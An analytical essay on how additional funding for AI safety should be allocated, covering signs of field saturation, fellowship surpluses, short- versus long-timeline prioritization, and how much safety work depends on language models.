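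Hiring hasn't kept up partly because few suitable people apply. Mendel was the only candidate left when the team offered him the job. The team wanted to hire three or four more people but wasn't sure it would find them. It planned to lower its hiring bar only slightly because it feared that lowering it a lot would do lasting harm, though Mendel acknowledged that this might be the wrong tradeoff.

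A funder can move more money with the same staff by making bigger grants. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Bigger grants ease the shortage of evaluators, but they favor organizations that are already well known, and in the medical research data returns fell fastest when more money went to the same people. A funder could therefore saturate a few large organizations while smaller ones are still waiting for a first conversation.

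The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The success rate of about 7% is weak evidence of whether the field is saturated, since many of the rejected applications may have been poor or irrelevant. The 41 shortlisted projects that got no money are better evidence, because they had passed a first review and their applicants had then worked with staff to improve their plans. The program had £27 million available, or up to £450,000 per funded project on average, so about £18 million more would have paid for all 41. Alignment research could have used that money well if reviewers scored the 41 close to the winners, but if the scores dropped steeply, the program had already found most of the good proposals.

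### Duplicated papers

No one seems to have counted duplicated papers in AI safety, and a simple count would be hard to interpret. Five teams testing the same method for detecting deception might be wasting effort, or they might be finding out whether it works on different models. A reviewer would have to ask what people believed before the fifth paper and whether that paper gave them reason to change their minds.

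Hiring patterns give an indirect clue about saturation. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organizations mainly wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an established line of research. MATS argued that training people to start new lines of research might be worth more to the field. If most newcomers join existing lines, those lines could become crowded while nobody works on nearby questions. Most of the technical organizations interviewed expected people who start new lines to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments.

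### More applicants than posts

Competition for training places is intense. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reports that many fellowships, short programs that train people to work in the field, accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That figure comes from Zurek's research, which was unpublished at the time. Pivotal, which runs one of these fellowships, puts its acceptance rate at around 3% and the range for similar programs at 1–5%. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish technical research programs in 2026.

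Acceptance rates exaggerate the competition because people apply to several programs. If the same 1,000 people apply to ten programs with 30 places each, every program accepts 3%, but as many as 300 people, or 30%, get a place somewhere. Some programs also take fewer fellows than they have room for, so a low rate doesn't always mean the program is full.

The number of graduates is more worrying. The whole field had about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025. If 80% of 2,000 fellows wanted to stay, the field would need 1,600 new posts in about a year. The actual number needed is lower, since some people complete two fellowships, return to university or join AI companies. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but Zurek suspects that less selective or less prestigious programs place fewer people. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of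 more than 600 alumni, covers only those who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, so it may miss many who left the field.

Even so, a surplus of graduates may not mean that the field has run out of useful research to do. The organizations MATS interviewed lacked senior people to supervise juniors. One experienced researcher can guide only a few newcomers before the quality of the work suffers, so organizations hired people who needed little guidance and turned away promising juniors even when they had money. Some of the larger organizations could have supervised more people but couldn't get approval to add staff. MATS trains fellows and was asking for donations when it published these results, but the finding that organizations couldn't absorb many fellows does little to support its case for funding.

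Employers also hire slowly. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews in 2026, describes one post that drew 670 applications, while other posts stayed open for months. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to start. Another organization found that people with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, and recruiters met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their résumés, which AI had apparently written. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the 18 job seekers came forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people.

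Basic training is the clearest case of saturation in the field, since more money for it would mostly add to the surplus. The surplus may also grow because the organizations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years as AI improves. Money for research managers could do more. Zurek lists them among the hardest people to find and notes that they don't need to be outstanding researchers.

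### Short of ideas, people or evaluators

A funder can tell these shortages apart by asking what would happen if one of them disappeared. If ideas are scarce, evaluators and skilled people would find little worth doing even if there were plenty of both. If people are scarce, funders will have lists of projects that nobody is available to run. If evaluators are scarce, finished proposals from capable teams will sit unread.

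There is good evidence that AI safety has useful projects with too few people to work on them. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* in late 2025 that most useful activities in the field had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders didn't receive promising applications. Examples included better systems for reporting AI incidents, technology for verifying international AI treaties, and policy advice in countries that funders have neglected. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving still saw more promising projects than people to work on them.

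But a funder can list a project before anyone has a workable plan for it. Some of these projects may lack founders because the people who know the subject best think they would fail. Recruiting more founders would help test this. If several capable people look into treaty verification and decide against it, the project lacked founders because the idea was weak.

The shortages also make each other worse. Evaluators need much more time to find a founder and help design an organization than to read an application. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for AI governance proposals partly to give its staff time for this work. Some people who might have applied now have no obvious way to do so, which could look to outsiders like a shortage of good proposals.

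A field that is short of people can still be temporarily saturated, because extra money mostly raises pay. That money is better spent training supervisors and evaluators, if they will be ready before AI arrives.

### What leaders in the field would fund

The organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed attendees in February 2026. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Respondents said whether the community should put fewer or more resources into various problems, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

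AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, averaged −0.14. When 58 respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between the United States and China ranked highest.

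The negative average for misaligned AI is a weak sign of saturation. If all 59 people answered, their scores add up to −8, and the average would have been zero if four people had answered "more" instead of "less". The average also hides a disagreement tied to when respondents expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could do over 90% of today's jobs. Those who gave even odds of it arriving by 2032 or earlier leaned toward more resources for misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned substantially toward fewer.

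Crowding alone can't easily explain this split, since both groups were looking at the same field. People who expect AI later may think others will do much of the work before it arrives. They may also consider the danger smaller. Respondents who gave later dates tended to give slightly lower estimates of existential risk (correlation −0.25).

After the organizers published the results, one reader objected that the summit had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, and that widely read memos by prominent attendees had promoted work on human takeover. The organizers agreed that the group was selected, but replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees themselves had voted those memos up. Another reader pointed out that other groups, including supporters of a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers,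 have their own views of the field. An attendee thought about half of the groups this reader listed were decently represented.

The other objection was to the wording. When asked whether a problem should get more resources, some people might imagine the whole field growing and answer "more" to everything, while others might imagine a fixed budget, where supporting one problem means cutting another. The −0.14 mixes both kinds of answer. It would be clearer to ask people how they would divide an extra $100 million, and then where they would take it from if the total couldn't grow. The survey is useful evidence that many leaders see better openings outside technical research, but it doesn't measure how much less the next dollar spent on technical research achieves.

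### Opportunities that the largest funder leaves to others

People who think AI safety needs more donors often cite an estimate that Coefficient Giving published on October 2, 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. The organization wrote that it could typically recommend opportunities to outside donors that were 2–5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety funding of Good Ventures, the field's largest funder. It published no calculation, and the article invited people giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch for advice.

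Most of the article's reasons concern who the donor is. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some promising work, including some conservative groups that might influence AI policy. A group trying to influence European policy benefits from European funders. Many grantees also don't want to get most of their money from one source, and independent donors may notice opportunities the largest funder has missed. The article also argued that the whole field was underfunded, since philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change. But that comparison is about total spending, not marginal returns.

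Matching may account for part of the multiple. If a grantee will take only half of its budget from Good Ventures, each outside dollar allows Good Ventures to give another. Suppose a dollar does r times as much good at this grantee as at Good Ventures' margin. The two dollars together do 2r units of good, minus the 1 unit that Good Ventures' dollar would have done elsewhere, for a gain of 2r − 1. That gain is 2 units when r = 1.5 and 5 when r = 3, so opportunities only 1.5 to 3 times as good could produce the whole range. If r = 1, the match adds nothing, because Good Ventures' dollar would have done as much good elsewhere.

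The estimate also predates the growth of 2026. The advantage of outside opportunities should have increased since then if Good Ventures' marginal return has fallen as its AI safety grants grew, but it should have shrunk if new donors have taken the best of those opportunities. Either way, the estimate applies to gaps that one funder leaves open, so a donor who gives more to that funder's existing grantees shouldn't expect the same multiple.

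### Verdicts for research, policy and advocacy

Parts of technical research are probably saturated, but the field as a whole isn't. Mendel's account and the Alignment Project's shortlist suggest that new areas can still absorb money when a knowledgeable evaluator and capable researchers are available. Basic training for juniors already produces more people than organizations can supervise, and more money for the best-known organizations probably achieves less per dollar than the first few grants did. Funders should also be wary of paying for research that AI companies would do for commercial reasons. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that such work adds less than it seems to, but that this applies much less to research that reduces existential risk without helping a company's business. The best technical grants are therefore probably on topics that companies have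 little reason to fund and that existing evaluators don't know well.

Policy work looks less saturated, although the evidence is thinner. Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance, which probably train several hundred people a year, but almost no recent public information on what employers need. The few policy interviews that MATS conducted suggested a shortage of people with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates didn't know how agencies work or how policy gets made, and they couldn't learn much of this from reading. So funding placements inside government offices should do more than funding another general course. Donors can also have an unusually large effect by funding groups whose politics or location make Good Ventures a poor fit as a funder.

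Advocacy shows the fewest signs of saturation. It was among the summit respondents' top choices. American private foundations such as Good Ventures can't pay for election campaigns and face tight limits on lobbying, which leaves more of this work to individual donors. But low funding doesn't guarantee high returns. A policy grantmaker told Zurek that feedback in this work is so weak and slow that even experienced advocates disagree about which of their actions helped. Donors therefore have better reason to believe that advocacy has room for more money than that any particular campaign will work. That room could also shrink quickly if one or two very wealthy donors took up the cause.

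## Whether short or long timelines deserve the next dollar

People in AI safety often call short timelines neglected, because few people will have worked on the problem by the time AI arrives. Short timelines can also look crowded, because funders now spend much of their money on work they hope will pay off within a few years. Both can be true. In the sample count, the early scenario got more relevant work than the late one during 2026, but the late one had received 4.7 times as much in total by the time AI arrived in each scenario.

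The total is the right figure for comparing timelines because it includes all useful effort before the decisive period, the months or years in which people make the choices that largely settle how AI turns out. Work done in 2026 makes up about 30% of that total for the early scenario and 2% for the late one, so a funder who looks only at this year's grants will badly misjudge the late scenario.

Even when the total is low, money may not add much to it quickly. Suppose pay rises and hiring is slow, so that only a third of each extra dollar for early arrival turns into extra work, while nearly all of a dollar for late arrival does. With η = 1, a unit of work on early arrival achieves 4.7 times as much progress as a unit on late arrival, but a dollar achieves only about 1.6 times as much. A researcher who switches to early-arrival work avoids this loss by supplying labor that is hard to buy.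 Donors and researchers who agree about everything else can therefore have good reasons to choose different timelines.

### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks most people in AI safety should focus on short timelines, partly because he considers them fairly likely. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. He also thinks people have more leverage if AI comes soon, partly because, as Cotton-Barratt argues, each person then supplies a larger share of the total effort.

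People can also target their work better when the date is near. If AI arrives in 2028, they probably know which companies will build it, what techniques those companies will use and which politicians will be in office. All of this may have changed by 2035. Toby Ord pointed out in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, that there were no large language models nine years earlier, and that China could have a strong chip industry of its own by 2035.

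Greenblatt's argument about risk is more open to dispute. He expects short timelines to be more dangerous, and thinks most kinds of work do more good where the danger is greater. He told 80,000 Hours that the safety community seemed to have focused too much on overly optimistic worlds, when a lot of the risk is in desperate ones. But if the danger is great enough, a little more work is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. For example, a project that multiplies the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 1.1 would reduce a 50% risk by 2.4 percentage points, but a 5% or 95% risk by less than half a point.

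Someone who puts the risk at 50% on short timelines and 5% on long ones should therefore favor short timelines, while someone who puts it at 95% on short timelines and 50% on long ones should favor long timelines. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) lists versions of both arguments. People who think catastrophe is unlikely overall will find most of the danger in unusually short timelines, while people who think it is very likely may see their best chance of success in long ones.

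Greenblatt also expects work on short timelines to stay fairly useful if AI comes later, and thinks work on long timelines would be less useful if AI comes sooner. The first claim seems right for methods of monitoring AI systems, which developers will need whenever those systems become dangerous. It seems less true of a lobbying campaign built around the current Congress.

### Levin's calculation, with crowding added

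Trevor Levin quantified these arguments in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* (2026). He starts with decision importance, the share of all important decisions about AI that people will make in a given period, weighted by how much each decision matters. Some of these decisions come before AI research is automated and others well after. Greenblatt gave a 50% chance of full automation by March 2031, but he put 60% of decision importance in 2033 or later.

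Levin then multiplied each period's decision importance by its estimated leverage. He used 3 for the period before 2029, 1 for each of the next two, and 1/3 for everything after 2036. The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which he rescaled to total 100%.

He warned that the multipliers were quite possibly totally wrong. He had adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and he thought the arguments for higher ratios were about as good as those for lower ones. The survey's age is also a problem because Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2024. Unless the respondents foresaw this growth, they probably pictured much less work on early arrival than people are now doing.

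The table shows what happens if useful effort for worlds in which AI arrives before 2029 is double what the respondents assumed. With η = 1, the multiplier of 3 becomes 1.5. The first two rows are Levin's, and the other three are illustrations.

| Share of the total (%) | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Adjusted for leverage | 44 | 24 | 19 | 13 |
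| Early effort doubles | 28 | 31 | 25 | 16 |
| Early decision importance doubles | 65 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Both double | 48 | 22 | 18 | 12 |

If effort before 2029 doubles and nothing else changes, 2029–2032 moves slightly ahead of the earlier period. The two periods tie when early effort is 1.8 times what the respondents assumed, or 3.2 times if η is 0.5 and 1.3 times if η is 2. The illustration probably overstates the change, because some of the extra work would still be useful after 2029 and would lower the multipliers for later periods too.

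Levin's multipliers already allow for neglectedness, so the adjusted shares compare what the next dollar would do in each period. They aren't a recommended budget. Levin thought the field's current split might not be far from 44/24/19/13. But if the field already had that split and his multipliers were right, a dollar would still do 3.4 times as much before 2029 as after 2036, and funders should keep moving money toward the early period.

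Forecasts have also moved earlier since Greenblatt supplied his figures. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster with the shortest timelines among them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

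Outsiders can't fully check the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines had shortened but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

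The last two rows of the table show the effect of such a change by raising decision importance before 2029 from 15% to 30% and shrinking the other periods' shares in proportion. Early arrival then keeps a large lead even if the effort devoted to it also doubles. The 2029–2032 period would catch up only if that effort reached 4.4 times what the survey respondents assumed. But decision importance may rise more slowly than the chance of early arrival. If companies or governments slow AI down in response to the same evidence, they will push some important decisions past 2028.

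Levin also questioned how much weight neglectedness deserves in a 2025 post in *tlevin's Quick takes*. He suggested looking directly at existing projects to see whether they had missed easy opportunities or whether a newcomer could improve on their work. He added that a crowded field is weak evidence that a problem is important and solvable. Michael Dickens, a researcher who has surveyed the field, replied that neglectedness was still a strong rule of thumb. For a donor looking at one project, Levin's advice is better than any multiplier, since an excellent team can be short of money in a crowded field. The multipliers are more useful to someone who has to choose an area before seeing any projects.

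### How good the future would be

In their note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill accept that neglectedness and higher risk are important points in favor of prioritizing short timelines. Their main objection is that the value of preventing an AI takeover also differs between scenarios.

In the 2027 scenario, an American company automates AI research in a world much like today's, and capabilities then rise very fast. If automation comes in 2035 instead, governments and businesses will have had almost a decade to get used to AI, the leading companies may have changed, and progress after automation will probably be slower. If it comes in 2045, progress will probably be slower still, but China is more likely to have a decisive lead.

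Each author estimated the chance that humanity gets a near-best future in each scenario, assuming it avoids an AI takeover. To do this, they multiplied the chances of clearing four hurdles. Power must not end up with fewer than 20 people, no other catastrophe may do lasting damage, enough of those in power must have good values, and society must reflect well and bargain fairly over competing values. Their results were:

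| Estimated value of the future without an AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's figures are much lower mainly because he is more pessimistic about values. For 2027 he gives a 16% chance that enough people in power have good ones, while Taylor gives 57%. The choice of timeline depends only on the ratios between scenarios, which are closer. (Taylor's listed probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, so the gap between 2035 and 2045 should be a little smaller than the table implies.)

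By Taylor's estimates, the future is worth 0.27 ÷ 0.21, or 1.29 times, as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. A person who could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to lower it by more than 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario to have greater leverage there. By MacAskill's estimates, the threshold is 1.54 points. These thresholds assume that the two scenarios are equally likely. If 2027 were half as likely as 2035, they would double to about 2.6 points on Taylor's estimates and 3.1 on MacAskill's.

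These thresholds are low enough that Levin's conclusion still holds. Suppose his multiplier of 3 measures only how much more risk a person can reduce before 2029. Adjusting for the value of the future lowers it to about 2.3 with Taylor's estimates or 1.9 with MacAskill's, and the period before 2029 would still lead 2029–2032, by 35 to 25 or 29 to 25. The earlier period would fall behind if early effort also doubled. The adjustment is rough because Forethought compared 2027 with 2035, and the resulting ranking is easily reversed.

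Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well clear the thresholds, and should focus on shorter timelines. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. They doubt that anyone could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars before AI research is automated if that happens by the end of 2027. Later automation gives funders more time to build up programs and perhaps to hire AI workers.

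Their reason applies most strongly to very large sums. A donor with $200,000 might find a good engineer who would leave a company next month to work on a project with an early deadline, and that grant would be almost the same as direct work. The donor should check that nobody else would have paid for it. A donor with $2 billion couldn't realistically find thousands of such people in a year, so most of the money would have to wait or go to organizations already growing as fast as they can.

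The advice also depends on the goal. Some people work to improve futures in which humanity avoids an AI takeover, for example by preventing coups that use AI. Their work matters only if humanity does avoid a takeover, which Taylor and MacAskill think is more likely on longer timelines. They tentatively suggest that these people focus on the 2045 timeline, although they aren't sure whether such work is easier or harder to do well on that timeline. Greenblatt is more sympathetic to this argument than to any other against his view, but he doubts that a large share of people should do this kind of work, or that it has more leverage on long timelines.

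### Work that can and can't wait

If AI arrives late, people will have years to prepare for it after 2028, whereas work for an early arrival has to happen now. This suggests doing short-timeline work first and moving to long-timeline work if AI turns out to be slow. Delaney adds that switching in this direction is easier, because people who discover they have more time can use some of it to make a new plan.

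The argument works well for a research project that takes two years and won't be needed until 2040. A team can work on something urgent first, then start the project in 2032 with better tools and a clearer idea of the problem. The argument works badly for anything that must happen in sequence. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 might finish in 2032 and be ready to lead a research group by 2037. If AI arrives in 2038, a funder who waited until 2033 to pay for the training can't make up for the missing years of experience with a bigger grant.

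Growing communities pose the same problem. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. At 15%, starting a similar community in 2030 instead of 2027 would leave it about a third smaller at every later date, and at 25%, about half the size. The loss is smaller if growth eventually levels off or if a late start can make use of better methods, but a funder who waits has to assume that one of these will happen.

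Ord gives examples of slow work that succeeded. He and MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These successes were picked with hindsight, and many new organizations and fields never grow. But anyone who had ruled out projects longer than three years would have missed them all.

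Ord's forecast for transformative AI is very wide, with a median date of 2038 and an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He applies this forecast to writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to find a publisher and reach readers. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Writing the book would then be better than a project that has its effect immediately if the book was more than 1.25 times as valuable before this discount.

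That figure depends heavily on the forecast. With a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, the book would have to be more than twice as good as the immediate project, and with an 80% chance, more than five times as good. Ord also says that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

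Levin works through a similar choice, whether to get a master's degree in public policy. The student would miss all of 2027 and 2028 but be 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036. Counting only decision importance, the student would do 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 units of good with the degree and 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 without it. With the leverage multipliers, the totals are 63 with the degree and 90 without it, so going straight to work is much better. If early effort has doubled, the totals are 63 and 67.5. A student who expected the degree to add 50% instead of 40% would then be indifferent.

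Waiting also assumes that the money will still be there. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that other major safety funders also have much of their wealth in AI, so the risk isn't limited to the Anthropic pledges. Another commenter thought a crash might not matter much because funding would be worth less if AI slowed down. In the sample count, removing the new AI wealth and half of the existing groups' later spending would cut the late scenario's lead over the early one from 4.7 times to about two.

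Funders who expect to do most long-timeline work later should therefore make an exception for things that take many years to build. Another introductory fellowship would be a poor choice because there is a surplus of newcomers. It would be better to train supervisors and to give long-term support to specialists in countries where safety work is just beginning.

### How much current work would pay off in time

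People also disagree about which timelines the field's current work favors. Ord thinks professionals working on AI already hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing. In a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens argued that much current safety work is most useful if AI is more than 15 years away. He cited forecasts that gave a 25–75% chance of transformative AI within 5–10 years.

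Dickens's main example is AI policy. The ideal approach would be to spend 10–20 years on research, let experts reach a consensus and then campaign for the policies they agree on. He expects AI to arrive before that process could finish. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that three times as many people research AI governance as advocate for it. He would put more money into drafting laws, briefing politicians, demonstrating dangerous capabilities to decision-makers and organizing peaceful public campaigns.

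Dickens spent three months on a very broad report, has no background in policy, and said he hadn't seriously tried to estimate how much work goes into research and advocacy. He also favors a moratorium on the most advanced AI development, which makes advocacy look more valuable to him than it would to someone who opposes a moratorium. The LinkedIn ratio is useful evidence that advocates are scarce, but a policy researcher whose report reaches a government next month may be doing short-timeline work.

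Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, made a similar complaint after METR's report. He thought that superintelligence might arrive around early 2028 if nobody slowed it down, and that most nontechnical safety people weren't following plans likely to produce results within 6–12 months. He wanted them to press AI companies to slow down or pause voluntarily, or to lobby California to require it. They could also lobby the federal government if a major AI incident occurred. For technical people outside the companies, he recommended measuring how far AI research has been automated and gathering evidence of misaligned behavior.

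Ord and Dickens may both be right, because a project chosen out of concern about short timelines can still produce results too late. A team might start a five-year research program in 2026 because it fears AI will arrive in 2028. The program belongs to the early scenario if classified by motive, but most of it belongs to a later one if classified by when the results could be used.

If Dickens is right, the fractions for early arrival in the sample count are too high. Halving them would cut useful effort for the early scenario to about $1,860 million, and the late scenario would then get 9.4 times as much instead of 4.7. With η = 1, this doubles the value of another unit of work that would help in time, but it is not a reason to fund more of the slow work that made the early scenario look well supported.

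To check whether he is right, funders could ask each grantee when the first useful result will be ready, who would use it and what that person could still change at that point. Two reviewers could then judge how much the work would help if AI arrived in 2028, 2035 or 2045. Their scores would be subjective, but they would show whether money described as urgent is paying for anything people could use by 2028.

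### What donors and workers should conclude

The table applies each view to people in different positions. Some entries are inferences, since none of these writers gave advice for every case.

| Who is choosing | Greenblatt and Levin | Taylor and MacAskill | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced worker who can start now | Work on short timelines | Short timelines for preventing takeover, about 2045 for improving the future afterward | Lean toward short timelines, but consider an outstanding project that takes longer |
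| Student or newcomer | Start useful work soon, unless more training adds a great deal | Prepare for 2035 or later if useful work by 2027 is unrealistic | Train for several years if the likely payoff is large |
| Small donor | Fund neglected work that would help before 2029 | Look first at projects for about 2035 | Compare urgent projects with unusually good slow ones |
| Large funder | Expand early work until its extra value falls to that of later work | Build programs for about 2035 | Make sure the whole field's work covers early and late arrival |

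Delaney takes a position between these. He finds the reasons for acting on shorter timelines a bit stronger, and suggests that people plan for the 30th percentile of their forecast, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. People who follow this rule can still plan for dates that are years apart. In the forecast that Ord quoted for Daniel Kokotajlo, who has since moved his dates forward, the 30th percentile fell around the start of 2029. In Ord's own forecast, it falls between 2031 and 2038. Delaney also thinks people at AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on earlier dates than high-school students should, even if they all have the same forecast.

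The case for short timelines is strongest for experienced people who can start now. They can do the work themselves instead of having to turn money into labor, and given the forecasts of November 2026, waiting is more likely to waste their chance. People have more reason to favor long timelines if their main goal is a better long-run future, or if they have an exceptional slow project that is good enough to make up for the risk of finishing too late.

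Small donors should start with specific projects. If a capable team could produce something useful in 2027 and can't get money elsewhere, the donor should probably fund it, even though short-timeline work as a whole has become popular with funders. If the only short-timeline groups the donor can find are established and already hiring as fast as they can, a slower project with a good leader and no other funder is likely to do more with the money.

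Large funders can't rely on a handful of urgent opportunities. Mowshowitz calls a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it has no fallback if AI takes longer. A single grant can fail one of these tests and still be worthwhile, but the field's work as a whole should pass both. A large funder should pay for every early project above its funding bar, then spend most of the rest on work for the early 2030s and on people and institutions that take years to develop.

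## Language-model-centered work and its neglected alternatives

The later AI transforms the world, the more time researchers have to replace the methods behind today's systems. A funder preparing for the 2030s therefore has to guess both what kind of AI will arrive and when. The leading systems of late 2026 all rely on language models, which learn to predict text and then practice tasks that their developers can grade. Most technical safety researchers study these systems, and much of their work will help only if the AI that matters most resembles today's.

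Safety work varies in how much it depends on language models, meaning how much value it would lose if powerful AI worked some other way. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out, would be useless for a system that doesn't reason in words. Tools for reading a network's internal signals might still work on another kind of neural network, though Arb Research describes a small group that expects these tools to fail if future AI runs on very different hardware. Security measures that stop thieves from copying an AI system's files would protect almost any kind of AI.

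### The share of people and money

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown by kind of AI system, but the staff list in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* allows a rough one. Combining its categories for technical organizations gives these totals:

| Main subject of the organization | Staff |
|---|---|
| Language-model safety, interpretability, testing, control and security | 340 |
| Mixed technical work and training programs | 210 |
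| Reinforcement learning, groups of AI systems, other subjects | 60 |
| Agent foundations, brain-like AI and other theory | 14 |

Probably about 85% of these people do work that depends on language models. That estimate includes nearly everyone in the top row, most people at the mixed organizations, and a minority of those working on reinforcement learning and similar subjects. The mixed organizations are the main uncertainty, because the top row makes up only 55% of the total. Including the 500 or more company employees who adjust the behavior of commercial models would raise the share above 90%.

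Money is probably even more concentrated, since experiments on language models need expensive computers and AI companies pay high salaries. If the 14 people in the bottom row cost $250,000 a year each, the total is $3.5 million, about 2% of what Coefficient Giving's technical team alone gave in 2025. A reasonable guess is that 95% of technical safety money goes to work that depends on language models, but funders don't label their grants this way.

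### Brain-like AI and theories of agents

The staff list has one person under brain-like AI, Steven Byrnes, and Arb Research puts the number of people working on it at one to five. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that human intelligence comes mainly from a single learning algorithm centered on the brain's cortex. He thinks this algorithm is more powerful than a language model, that nobody understands it yet, and that someone will eventually work it out or reinvent it.

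Byrnes expects the resulting AI to plan using its own model of the world and to learn from rewards. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, the code that scores how well things are going. A badly chosen one could produce a very capable system that is indifferent to human welfare, so he is trying to work out what the code should contain. One of his plans is to give the AI particular desires, such as wanting to follow the law, and another is to copy something like the drives behind human compassion.

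He thinks both plans have severe problems that may have no solution. For example, human drives might produce kindness only in beings that live at human speed, among others of roughly equal power. For 2026, he planned to draft reward functions and training environments, or make progress toward proving that no solution exists. The Astera Institute has funded him since August 2022.

Agent foundations researchers want exact definitions of what it means for something to have goals, make plans or change itself, so that they can prove when such a system would stay safe. People often ask them what experiments they plan to run. Alex Altair answers in *Agent foundations* that they don't need to work with real systems, because the subject doesn't depend on what a system is made of. They don't yet know which mathematical objects to study, which Altair thinks makes the research harder.

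The 2025 list has eight people in agent foundations, five of them at Dovetail Research, where Altair works. A correction posted under *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* put Dovetail's average for that year at two people. The wider community is larger than the 2025 list. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a conference of about 35 people in March 2026, presumably including students and academics who are not on the staff list.

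Two more of the eight work at CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's research group. Kosoy's proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes a theory that could be used to prove an alignment method effective under clearly stated assumptions. The proposal asked donors on the funding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher but raised nothing.

A correct theory of agents should apply both to language models and to the kind of AI Byrnes studies, so agent foundations, unlike his work, isn't a bet against language models. A funder can add up its expected good in each scenario.

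Some neglected research also stays close to current AI. In June 2026, people from UK AISI's alignment team and the theory group Timaeus founded Sequent, a nonprofit that Import AI (2026) describes as having a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. Its founders doubt that experiments at AI companies can show in advance that training a superintelligent system will go well. They want to prove that alignment methods would work under certain assumptions about training, and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. *Sequent scale and automation* acknowledges that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train the largest models. A donor who expects language models to lead but wants to support neglected work could fund this kind of theory.

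### How likely the alternative must be

Let A be the scenario in which the decisive AI systems are language models or close descendants, and B the scenario in which they work differently. Under the model used so far, B deserves the next dollar if

w_B × x_B^(−η) > w_A × x_A^(−η)

Rearranging gives the break-even test:

w_B ÷ w_A > (x_B ÷ x_A)^η

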